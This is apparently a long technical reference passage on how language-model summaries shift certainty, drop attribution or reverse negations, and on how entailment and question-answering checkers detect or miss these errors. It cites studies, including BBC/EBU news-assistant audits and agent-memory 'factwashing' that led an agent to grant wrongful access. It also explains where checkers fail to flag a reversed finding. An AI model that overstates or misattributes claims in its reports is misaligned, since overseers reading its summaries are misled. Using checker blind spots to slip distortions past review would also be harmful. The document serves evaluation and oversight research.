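Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, while models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

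Shortening a sentence tends to remove hedges, but it does not fully explain the shift toward certainty. Among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty about half the time. The models' own opinions did not explain the shift either. A model's agreement with a finding barely correlated with the change in certainty (about −0.1), in contrast to the silent inversions in FaithConflict. Belem and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that models may have picked up the confident style of science journalism or that training may reward decisive answers.

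Repeated rewriting increased overstatement in medical text. Each model paraphrased its own previous output for five rounds, and the judge compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion came in the first round. For X-ray sentences, the share of claims with raised certainty kept climbing, from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the share with lowered certainty stayed flat. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific ones, so later rounds had more hedges left to remove.

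The figures closest to ordinary summarising are much lower. When models paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. When they paraphrased or simplified whole X-ray findings sections, the rate was 2% to 5%. In these tests, the judge first had to find the matching claim in each text, and the team has not yet validated this version of the judge against people.

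### What instructions and settings change

Instructions can balance increases and decreases in certainty across many summaries and still leave many individual summaries distorted. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning and degree of certainty and to avoid hallucination, the distortion rate for news fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases and decreases became roughly equal in number. That balance is little help to an overseer who reads one summary, because about four in ten rewrites still changed the degree of certainty.

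A vaguer instruction may even make overgeneralisation worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the number of generalised summaries fell from 31 in 100 to 24.

The two studies found opposite effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended low settings. In Belem and colleagues' tests, temperature 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20% compared with temperature 1. Peters and Chin-Yee also found Claude to be the most faithful model family, but in Belem and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted the certainty of 74.8% of news rewrites and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 shifted 55.7%. The studies used different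 models, tasks and measures, so neither set of recommendations will necessarily apply to inspection reports or court records.

### When hedges disappear and certainty does not rise

Counting only the hedges in a summary can be misleading, because the summary may also have lost words that express certainty. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2 7B, to summarise transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, then compared how often certain kinds of words occurred in the transcripts and the summaries. Tentative words were rarer in the summaries, as Belem and colleagues' results would suggest, but so were words that express certainty. Emotional, social and conversational language also declined, while institutional and technical terms became more prominent.

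The summaries still changed how another model judged the videos. One author had labelled 64 videos as fake and 10 as real. The second model mistook only one fake video for real when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries. Part of this was a general lean towards "real", since the model also recognised eight of the ten real videos from summaries and only four from transcripts. But its overall accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%. Wake and colleagues attribute the change to the summaries making rambling and emotional talks sound coherent and authoritative. If so, a checker that looks only for lost hedges or added words of certainty would miss part of the change.

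### Why "X said p" does not establish p

"X said *p*" can be true even if *p* is false, but some other verbs imply that *p* is true. In the audit-log example, "The contractor discovered that the gaps were deliberate" can be true only if the gaps were deliberate. A summary that replaces "said" with "discovered" or "revealed" therefore asserts the speaker's claim as fact, even if it still names the speaker.

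A report of what somebody said can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how much more likely the person would be to say *p* if it were true than if it were false:

odds of *p* afterwards = odds of *p* before × P(X says *p* | *p* is true) ÷ P(X says *p* | *p* is false)

Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the gaps were deliberate, or odds of 1 to 4. If the contractor is honest and saw the files, they might be nine times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds then rise to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the contractor has a grudge and would have made the accusation either way, the chance stays at 20%. If the summary contains only "The gaps were deliberate", the official can't make this calculation.

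### News answers from AI assistants

The largest tests of attribution come from broadcasters. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, more than half the answers had significant issues, and almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. The BBC then repeated the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 common questions without knowing which assistant had written each answer.

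At least one significant issue affected 45% of the answers. That figure combines quite different faults, and an answer could have several of them:

| Fault | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: the cited source does not support the claim, or is missing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including wrong quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact, or wrongly attributed | 6% |

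Sourcing faults mostly affect whether a reader can verify a claim, which may still be correct. Gemini had far more of them, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. It often wrote "according to" a broadcaster and then linked to a different source or to nothing. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Rates of significant accuracy issues were much more even, at 18% to 22% across all four assistants.

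The 6% is the closest figure to a rate of attribution shifts, as this reference uses the term. In one case, Copilot presented as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Other attribution shifts were counted under different headings. ChatGPT attributed a remark by one of Volodymyr Zelensky's ministers to Zelensky himself, which counted as a wrong quotation. Gemini attributed a view about the causes of the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, whose staff could find similar statements only in interviews with experts. That counted as a sourcing fault. The full rate of attribution shifts is therefore probably higher than 6%, but the published categories do not show by how much.

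In one case, Perplexity made the same mistake as Summary B, which turned a lack of evidence into a denial. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not.

In the BBC's own results, significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of answers to 37% between the two rounds, and confusion of opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3%. These figures come from a few hundred answers, and the first round used paid versions of some products while the second used free ones. The second round dates from May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, so its rates are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service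 media* (2026), published in July, still cited the 2025 results.

These tests also require an assistant to find its sources before summarising them, and many of the accuracy errors came from out-of-date pages.

### Hearsay in an agent's memory

Some AI agents keep a memory of short notes that a model extracts from conversations for later use. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses the term "factwashing" for notes that keep a claim but omit who said it, how sure they were or when it was true. In the paper's opening example, a user tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory records that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and the agent later gives her access she should not have.

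To find out how common this is, Kwon sorted bad notes by what had gone wrong. Of the 20 bad notes from conversations built to contain hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. Of the 29 bad notes from business emails, only 2 (7%) had lost one of these, and the other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. These percentages are shares of the bad notes, so they don't show how common such losses are among all notes. Kwon also made all the judgements alone, and on a second reading gave the same label to only 28 of 40 email notes.

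Kwon's checker uses word lists instead of a language model. It pairs each stored sentence with the source sentence that shares the most content words, then looks for hedges, attributions or negations that have disappeared. Kwon tested the word lists on sentences that other researchers had annotated:

| Type of wording | Sensitivity | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 94% | 89% |
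| Hedges | 66% | 89% |
| Attribution | 49% | 91% |

English has few explicit words for "not", so a list can cover nearly all of them, but it has too many ways to signal doubt or hearsay for a list to do the same. When Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, sensitivity on that set rose from 25% to 92%. On a second set, written afterwards, it was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%, or four of the 14 cases. The list still missed "overheard" and "my sense is". Even the 94% for negation covers only explicit wording, so the list could miss a reversal made with "lack", "fail to" or an antonym.

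The checker also raises many false alarms. On the email notes, only about a third of its flags were on notes that Kwon had labelled bad, because a dropped "he said" usually does no harm when nobody disputes the claim. When Kwon ran it on news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three annotators had passed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, raised no false alarms on 44 real notes but missed 14 of the 20 bad ones, often with the explanation that the note had captured the "core fact".

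An earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), shows why the lost wording matters. Kwon gave five models a note about Alice, who was entitled only to view files, and asked them to decide on access requests. When the note stated flatly that Alice had administrator clearance, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to four of the models, while the fifth still granted 47%. With "rumor has it", four models granted nothing and the fifth granted 40%. For these models, attributing the claim to a speaker did little to prevent wrong approvals unless the wording also expressed doubt. A human official might pay more attention to the speaker.

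This can go wrong without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role, in a session that was never passed to the memory. Two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent wrongly granted 69% and 75% of the requests, respectively. When the correction came in the same session as the promotion, both products updated the note and the agent granted none. A more recent experiment in *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) suggests that a labelled field for certainty survives compression better than a remark in brackets.

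### How far the figures can be compared

| Study | What counts as an error | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | A new generalised conclusion | Summaries of medical abstracts by six recent models, plain prompt | 14–71% |
| Belem and colleagues | Any shift in certainty | Rewritten sentences | 30–49% |
| Belem and colleagues | Any shift in certainty | Matched claims in whole documents | 2–25% |
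| EBU | Significant confusion of opinion and fact | Answers about the news | 6% |
| Kwon | Lost hedge, attribution, negation or scope | Bad memory notes | 7% (email), 55% (hearsay) |

The studies behind these rates count different things, so the rates don't show that certainty shifts are five or ten times as common as attribution shifts. Belem and colleagues count every shift their judge detects, while the EBU's 6% includes only faults that a journalist considered significant. With the stricter threshold, the certainty rate for news rewriting is 4% to 16%, much closer to the EBU's figure. The choice of denominator matters just as much. Kwon's two email cases are 7% of the bad notes but only about 2% of the 94 usable notes in the sample, which deliberately included a larger share of flagged notes than the full collection.

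The categories also overlap. A missing "according to" can count as a rise in certainty, and Kwon counts lost hedges and missing attributions together. A fair comparison would need people to label both kinds of shift in the same summaries, with the same threshold for seriousness.

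## Checking a summary by entailment

An entailment model estimates whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). To check a summary, researchers use all or part of the source as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis.

### How an entailment model scores a sentence

A typical model works in four steps:

1. It joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence and splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
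2. A neural network turns the sequence into a list of numbers that represents the two texts together.
3. A final layer converts this list into three raw scores, *z*ₑ for entailment, *z*ₙ for neutrality and *z*꜀ for contradiction.
4. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For entailment, it is P(entailment) = exp(*z*ₑ) ÷ [exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*ₙ) + exp(*z*꜀)].

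For example, raw scores of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the model's answer is "contradiction". The model learns to produce these scores from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. The sentences in SNLI, one of the best-known collections, come from image captions. MNLI, a later collection, covers more kinds of writing.

### Training on artificial errors

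Early attempts to apply these models to summaries failed. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested an MNLI-trained model on real summary sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. They thought news articles differed too much from the training pairs, and that the pairs probably contained few errors of the kind summarisers make.

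They therefore generated errors and trained a checker, FactCC, to recognise them. A program picked a sentence from a news article and paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. It labelled both the original and the paraphrase consistent with the article. It then made inconsistent versions by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun, or by negating a verb. This gave about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. FactCC took the whole article as the premise and had a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 sentences the researchers had labelled by hand.

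The negation rule chose an auxiliary verb such as "was" or "had" and added "not", or removed the "not" if there was one, so that "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted". From sentence (1) of the audit-log report, the rule would produce "found no evidence that the agent hadn't altered the audit log". It would never drop the "no" from "no evidence", as Summary A does, or replace "approved" with "rejected".

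No edit deliberately removed a hedge or a speaker. But one step deleted or repeated random words in every example to imitate clumsy machine writing, and left the label unchanged. It must sometimes have deleted a "not" or a "may" from a sentence labelled consistent.

FactCC did not transfer well to other data. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested it on six collections of labelled summaries. It scored 75.9% on FactCC's own test set and between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five.

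### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues instead attributed the early failures to researchers giving whole articles to entailment models trained on pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the article did not support the third sentence. When the model compared that sentence with each article sentence separately, the highest entailment score was 0.04.

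Their method, SummaC, therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair, which fills a grid. Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. SummaC keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these over the *N* sentences of the summary:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

In the example, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67.

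The grid below applies the method to the audit-log report. Each cell gives the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction, in that order. The numbers are illustrative and show roughly what a good model should produce.

| Source sentence | Summary A: reviewers found evidence | Summary B: agent did not alter the log | Summary C: gaps were deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Reviewers found no evidence | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.97 / 0.02 |
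| (2) Two sessions lost, tampering may have gone unseen | 0.02 / 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.83 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 |
| (3) One contractor said the gaps were deliberate | 0.01 / 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.67 / 0.03 |
| Best entailment score | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The checker labels Summary A a contradiction and Summaries B and C neutral, which is logically correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all three.

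An entailment check that averages sentence scores might miss a reversed finding in a longer summary. Suppose Summary A is one sentence of five and the other four each score 0.98. The average is then 0.79, and the summary passes with its central finding reversed. Laban and colleagues tried using the lowest sentence score instead, but balanced accuracy on their six collections fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, presumably because one mistaken low score was then enough to fail a faithful summary. An overseer can avoid choosing between the average and the lowest score by looking at each sentence's score.

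A second version of SummaC learned to weigh all the entailment scores in a column, and did better on the same collections (74.4%). But on ten more recent datasets, which *MiniCheck* (described below) combined, the simple version did better, scoring 67.9% against 62.1% for the learned one.

### Longer passages and fewer labels

Comparing a claim with one source sentence at a time fails when its support is spread over several. AlignScore, published in 2023, instead compares each summary sentence with passages of about 350 tokens. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it scores each sentence by its best-matching passage and averages the scores, as SummaC does. Its training data contained 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

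More training data did not make AlignScore reliable on details. When Wang and colleagues gave it a passage about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, a claim that misspelled her name as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. In another test, removing the comma from "2,000 ft" cut the score from 0.98 to 0.02. They retrained a similar model on a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. This model had a higher average score than AlignScore on all four benchmarks they used.

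*MiniCheck* (2024) addressed scattered support by training a checker on documents in which no single sentence supports the claim. For example, given the claim "the agent ran for three weeks", GPT-4 might write one sentence with the start date and another with the end date, then a document that includes both. If it rewrites the document without one of the dates, the document no longer supports the claim. The best version of the checker was trained on 14,000 examples made with methods like this and 21,000 ordinary entailment pairs. Its balanced accuracy on the combined benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test items cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at the prices of the time.

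| Checker | Premise | Training examples | Output used as the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Whole article | 1 million, artificial | Consistent or inconsistent |
| SummaC (simple version) | One sentence | 371,000 | Probability of entailment |
| AlignScore | About 350 tokens | 4.7 million | Probability of "aligned" |
| MiniCheck | Document | 35,000, partly artificial | Supported or unsupported |

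None of the four distinguishes contradictions from other unsupported claims. MiniCheck merges contradiction and neutrality into "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. One advantage is that the checker flags Summaries B and C along with A. But Summary A, which reverses the finding, then gets the same label as a harmless addition such as "The agent had been running for three weeks." Rarity is a poor reason to merge the labels if the user is looking for reversals, because a rare and serious error is the one most worth reviewing first.

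A checker could report two numbers for each summary sentence, its highest entailment score and its highest contradiction score. In the grid, these are 0.02 and 0.97 for Summary A, and 0.25 and 0.15 for Summary B, so the official would know to read A first. Laban and colleagues found that adding contradiction scores hardly changed SummaC's accuracy (74.0% with them and 74.4% without). That experiment only tested whether the checker could separate consistent from inconsistent summaries, so it doesn't show how well contradiction scores separate reversals from invented details.

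The model also needs to have learned to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of support. When Wang and colleagues retrained their version of AlignScore, some of the data was labelled only "aligned" or "not aligned", and they relabelled most of the "not aligned" examples as contradictions. A high contradiction score from a model trained this way may mean only that the source doesn't support the summary.

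FactCC is now mainly of historical interest. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) still counted SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck among the widely used checkers. The paper tested a newer version of MiniCheck that has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), nine times as many as the original, and can take in 32,000 tokens at once. Some researchers have moved to general language models. In 2026, two teams, Zahraei et al. and Belem et al., used them as judges to detect reversals and certainty shifts.

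### Long documents

A court judgment or an inspection report may be too long for a checker to process in one piece. The usual solution is to find the passages most relevant to each summary sentence and check the sentence only against those. Mujahid and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. A separate model turns every source sentence and every summary sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar content get similar embeddings.
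2. For each summary sentence *s*ⱼ, the program finds the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. It extends each of these by *w* sentences on either side, which gives *K* snippets, *d*ⱼ,₁ to *d*ⱼ,ₖ.
4. A checker *M* scores the summary sentence against each snippet, and the program keeps the highest score: score(*s*ⱼ) = maxₖ *M*(*s*ⱼ, *d*ⱼ,ₖ).
5. The program averages these scores over the summary.

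Retrieving only the source sentences most similar to a claim reduces the false matches that come from taking the highest score over many sentences. Suppose a model wrongly treats an unrelated source sentence as support 0.2% of the time. If the errors are independent, an unsupported claim checked against 500 sentences has a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). With five sentences, the chance is about 1%. The real gain is smaller, because the five sentences most similar to a claim are also the ones the model is most likely to mistake for support.

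But retrieval can leave out the sentence that matters. For Summary B, a search would find sentence (1), which also mentions the agent and the audit log. Sentence (2), about the lost sessions, shares hardly any words with Summary B. In the three-sentence report, setting *w* to 1 includes sentence (2) as a neighbour of sentence (1). In a long report, the lost sessions might appear in an annex, far outside the window.

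Wider windows raised most scores in Mujahid and colleagues' tests. On summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, the average AlignScore rose from 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences to 0.64 with two on each side, while the average SummaC score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues treat the increase as an improvement, but nobody had labelled these summaries as faithful or unfaithful, so the extra context may have revealed real support or given the model more text to mistake for support.

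### Contradictions elsewhere in the source

A checker that keeps only the best-supporting passage can miss another passage that contradicts the summary. Suppose page 2 of a report says "All nine sessions were recovered", and a correction on page 40 says that two were not. A summary that repeats page 2 would get an entailment score of perhaps 0.99. The correction would produce a high contradiction score, but SummaC and AlignScore don't use contradiction scores.

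*MiniCheck* applies the same rule to whole documents. When there are several, a claim passes if any one of them supports it, even if others contradict it. This is reasonable for a web search, where most pages will be irrelevant, but risky for a file of witness statements, where one witness may say that a supervisor approved a change and another may deny it. A summary that reports the approval as settled would pass despite the disagreement.

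Also using the highest contradiction score would catch such cases, but it would cause false alarms. Sentences taken out of context often seem to conflict when they are about different dates, people or sessions, and this is more likely with a longer source. The alarm is still useful if the program shows the conflicting sentence, because a reader can usually tell quickly whether both sentences are about the same event.

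### Hedges

Entailment treats overstatement and understatement differently. If a claim *p* is true, then "possibly *p*" is also true in the logical sense, but the reverse does not hold:

*p* ⊨ possibly *p*, but possibly *p* ⊭ *p*

A good entailment model should therefore flag a summary that changes "tampering may have gone unseen" to "tampering went unseen". But it should pass a summary that changes "the agent altered the log" to "the agent may have altered the log", because the original statement entails the weaker one. An official who reads that summary would think a confirmed breach was still an open question.

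This gap matters because models do add caution. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests with health misinformation from Reddit, summaries departed from the posts mainly by hedging. Most entailment checks would pass a summary that says the author "claims" something the source states outright.

A partial remedy is to check entailment in both directions between matching sentences. If the source says "the agent altered the log" and the summary says "the agent may have altered the log", the summary sentence does not entail the source sentence, so the reverse check catches the added "may". This doesn't work on whole summaries, because they nearly always leave something out and so rarely entail their source.

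It is less certain whether models catch the overstatements they should. The artificial errors in FactCC's training data involved names, numbers, pronouns and negation. Wang and colleagues added altered names and numbers, and *MiniCheck* removed supporting evidence. None of these methods was designed to teach a model that dropping "may" changes the meaning. The scores on SummaC's six collections and on LLM-AggreFact don't show whether models catch lost hedges, because each dataset has a single score that doesn't separate out this error.

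### Reported speech

Sentence (3) would entail Summary C if it used "discovered" instead of "said", so a model must distinguish between the two verbs to score the summary as neutral. A model that relies on shared wording would pass Summary C with either verb, because the contractor's claim closely matches the summary.

Modern entailment models use more than shared wording. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of checkers on 11 datasets, includes pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but differ in meaning, often because two names are swapped. In one pair, a band's drummer and producer switch roles. The entailment models separated these pairs from true paraphrases well. But these pairs test who did what, while Summary C depends on whether anyone other than the contractor vouches for the claim.

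Test designers can also accept attribution shifts without noticing. *MiniCheck* illustrates its method with a radio-style interview about flight delays. The interviewer, Lin, predicts that some airlines "are going to say" that weather and labour problems are out of their control. The guest, Trippler, accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. According to the summary, some airlines "argue" that they can control neither, "but experts disagree".

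The paper splits this into four facts and faults only one, the claim that experts disagree about the weather. By a stricter standard, the other three have problems too. The airlines have not argued anything yet (Lin only predicted that they would), and the "experts" are one guest. A checker trained on labels like these will learn to accept such changes.

Kryściński and colleagues considered a separate category for quotations credited to the wrong person but decided against it. FactCC's name swaps can replace one speaker with another, as when "Guy Luzon had said" becomes "Bordeaux had said", but they never delete the speaker. A user who cares about attribution should therefore test a checker on sentences like Summary C before relying on it.

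### Negation

Reversed statements are often the easiest errors for an entailment model to detect. In an example from *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), the premise is "There is no man walking outside" and the hypothesis is "A man is walking outside". The model correctly assigns contradiction a probability of 0.993. Two of its input features directly encode the presence of negation, although other features contributed more to this result.

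A model may learn to treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction, regardless of what the word applies to. It would catch Summary A, but it might wrongly flag "Two sessions are missing" as contradicting "Two sessions could not be recovered", because only the second contains "not". It might also wrongly pass Summary B, because "found no evidence" and "did not alter" both contain a negation and so appear to agree.

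Ordinary training data does little to prevent this. *ScoNe* (2023) reviews earlier work and reports that negation is underrepresented in language-understanding benchmarks and, where it does occur, often has no effect on the correct label. It also reports that BERT, the 2018 language model on which FactCC was built, failed two tests of reasoning with negation after training on SNLI and MNLI. BERT passed after further training on examples like those in the tests, so the failure came from the training data rather than a limit of the model.

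One of those tests covers an error that could easily mislead an overseer. In a positive sentence, a specific claim entails a more general one, so if reviewers found evidence of log tampering, they found evidence of misconduct. Negation reverses the direction, so "no evidence of misconduct" entails "no evidence of log tampering", but not the other way round, since the reviewers may have looked only at the log. A summary that changes "no evidence of log tampering" to "no evidence of misconduct" would clear the agent of far more than the review did. A model that has learned only that specific claims entail general ones would wrongly accept that summary.

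Models also have trouble with the scope of a negation. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) tests them on sentences in which the negation covers only part of the meaning, such as "Not the first time that they pulled that off". "Not" applies to "the first time", so they did pull it off. In the experiments, this test was harder for models than existing negation tests. "Not all nine sessions were recovered" has the same structure.

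General language models had similar trouble. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested several of them on Truong and colleagues' test and others, without special training. Most scores were low and larger models did hardly any better, though the results are too old to be strong evidence about the models of late 2026. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traced failures in open models, such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", to parts of the network that favour the answer that would fit without the negation.

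Specialised checkers also struggle with negations that don't change a summary's meaning. When Mujahid and colleagues rewrote summaries with logically equivalent negations, this affected even MiniCheck, whose scores otherwise barely moved. The effect was especially clear on court judgments.

### Entailment and question answering compared

*TRUE* tested 12 automatic methods, including entailment models and checkers based on question answering, on summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. It evaluated each method by ROC AUC, the chance, as a percentage, that the method scores a randomly chosen faithful text higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Random guessing would give 50.

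The table shows averages over nine of the 11 datasets and results on two individual datasets. The averages leave out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.

| Method | Average of nine | One-sentence news summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment model (11 billion parameters) | 81.5 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| SummaC, simple version | 81.4 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Q², question answering | 80.7 | 70.9 | 86.1 |
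| FactCC | 66.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 |
| First three combined | 86.0 | 84.8 | 90.4 |

The top three methods have almost the same average but different strengths. An entailment model did best on four of the five summary datasets, while Q² did best on two of the three chatbot datasets. Averaging the three scores for each text gave a result 4.5 points higher than the best single method. *TRUE* concludes that entailment and question answering are complementary. In most cases where the combination was right and at least one method was wrong, only one was wrong, and the other two offset its error. The methods are not fully independent, since Q² uses an entailment model to compare answers.

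Combining the three methods does not fix the errors they share. All three accepted the claim that "philately" is a French word, although the source says it is an English word based on a French one. Another summary said that a French politician's wife "worked illegally", when police had only questioned the couple over claims that she was paid for fake work. Most of the summary's details were correct, and the questions about those details raised Q²'s average. All three methods also did worse on sources longer than about 200 tokens.

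Running three large models takes a lot of computation. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the scores of three existing checkers as approximate labels for real model outputs, then trained one small model on them. This model has 435 million parameters and averaged 84.8 on the same nine datasets. The paper attributes its success to training on text written by models, since artificial errors like FactCC's differ from the errors that summarisers make. By the same reasoning, such a checker may need retraining when the summarisers change.

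### Results on newer summaries

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested checkers on summaries of long documents, with human labels for every sentence. The DiverSumm dataset contains summaries by older systems, and the UniSumEval dataset also includes summaries by language models up to GPT-4 Turbo. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for AlignScore.

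| | DiverSumm | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences | 3,143 | 5,299 |
| Unfaithful sentences | 320 | 392 |
| Sentences flagged | 1,388 | 904 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 39% |
| Specificity | 60% | 85% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 18% | 17% |

More than four in five flags were false on both datasets. On UniSumEval, AlignScore also missed most of the errors. A reviewer who checked every flag would read 904 sentences, find about 154 errors and miss 238.

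The scores were least informative for the strongest summarisers. AlignScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.40 on UniSumEval summaries by systems that predate large language models, but −0.04 on those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. On the newer systems' summaries, correlations for the original MiniCheck and its larger successor were also near zero (−0.02 and 0.01), and the best result, from Google's general model Gemini, was only 0.14. Better summarisers make fewer errors, which leaves less variation for a score to match, but Zhong and Litman also found that the remaining errors were harder to see.

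In one of their examples, GPT-3.5's summary reverses a character's role. A science-fiction story opens with Starrett Blade trapped by Devil Garrett, a feared space pirate, and later shows that Blade hunts pirates. The summary called Blade "a space pirate". The opening sentence contains both names and the word "pirates", so it seems to support the claim, while the evidence against it comes later in the story. AlignScore and the original MiniCheck both missed the error. Only GPT-4o and a modified version of the larger MiniCheck caught it. The modified version divides the document according to its structure and gives some sentences more weight than others.

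## Checking a summary by asking questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about its content should get the same answer from the source as from the summary. One family of checkers tests this directly and is good at catching a wrong name or place. With the usual kind of question, though, a summary that reverses a finding can still get a perfect score.

### The procedure

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, set out the steps that most of these checkers share:

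1. A program picks phrases out of the summary, usually noun phrases and names. Each phrase is an expected answer.
2. A model trained to write questions produces a question for each phrase, with the summary as context.
3. A second model, the answerer, tries each question on the summary. The program discards questions that don't lead back to the expected answer.
4. The answerer tries the remaining questions on the source.
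5. The program compares each answer from the source with the expected answer, and averages the results.

For *N* phrases, the score is

score = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ sim(*A*(*q*ᵢ, *D*), *a*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is a phrase, *q*ᵢ is its question, *A*(*q*ᵢ, *D*) is the answer from the source *D*, and sim measures how similar the two answers are.

The early checkers measured word overlap with F1, the same harmonic mean that ROUGE uses. Precision is the share of words in the source's answer that also occur in the expected answer, and recall is the reverse:

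F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives an example in which a summary dates an attack to "Friday afternoon" and the article's answer is "Friday". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Another question is where some mummified birds were found. The answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" are both right, but F1 is 0 because they share no words.

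### From FEQA to QAFactEval

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) followed this procedure, using F1 to score the answers and counting "unanswerable" as wrong. They checked 100 questions by hand and found that about 94% were sound, but the question-answering model responded correctly to only 78%.

QAGS, a checker built by Wang, Cho and Lewis, uses a model to answer 20 questions from the article and again from the summary, then compares the two answers to each question. The answering model was its weak point. On a sample of questions, it got 32.5% wrong when it answered from the article and under 2% wrong when it answered from the one-sentence summary.

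*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adds questions written from the source to find out what the summary leaves out. Another model weights these questions by importance.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) swapped the components one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing F1 with a model trained on people's judgements of whether two answers match raised balanced accuracy from 71.7% to 77.5%. Long questions of about 17 words, which repeat much of the summary sentence, worked better than short ones. A better question-answering model made little difference.

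The table gives each checker's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness, for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

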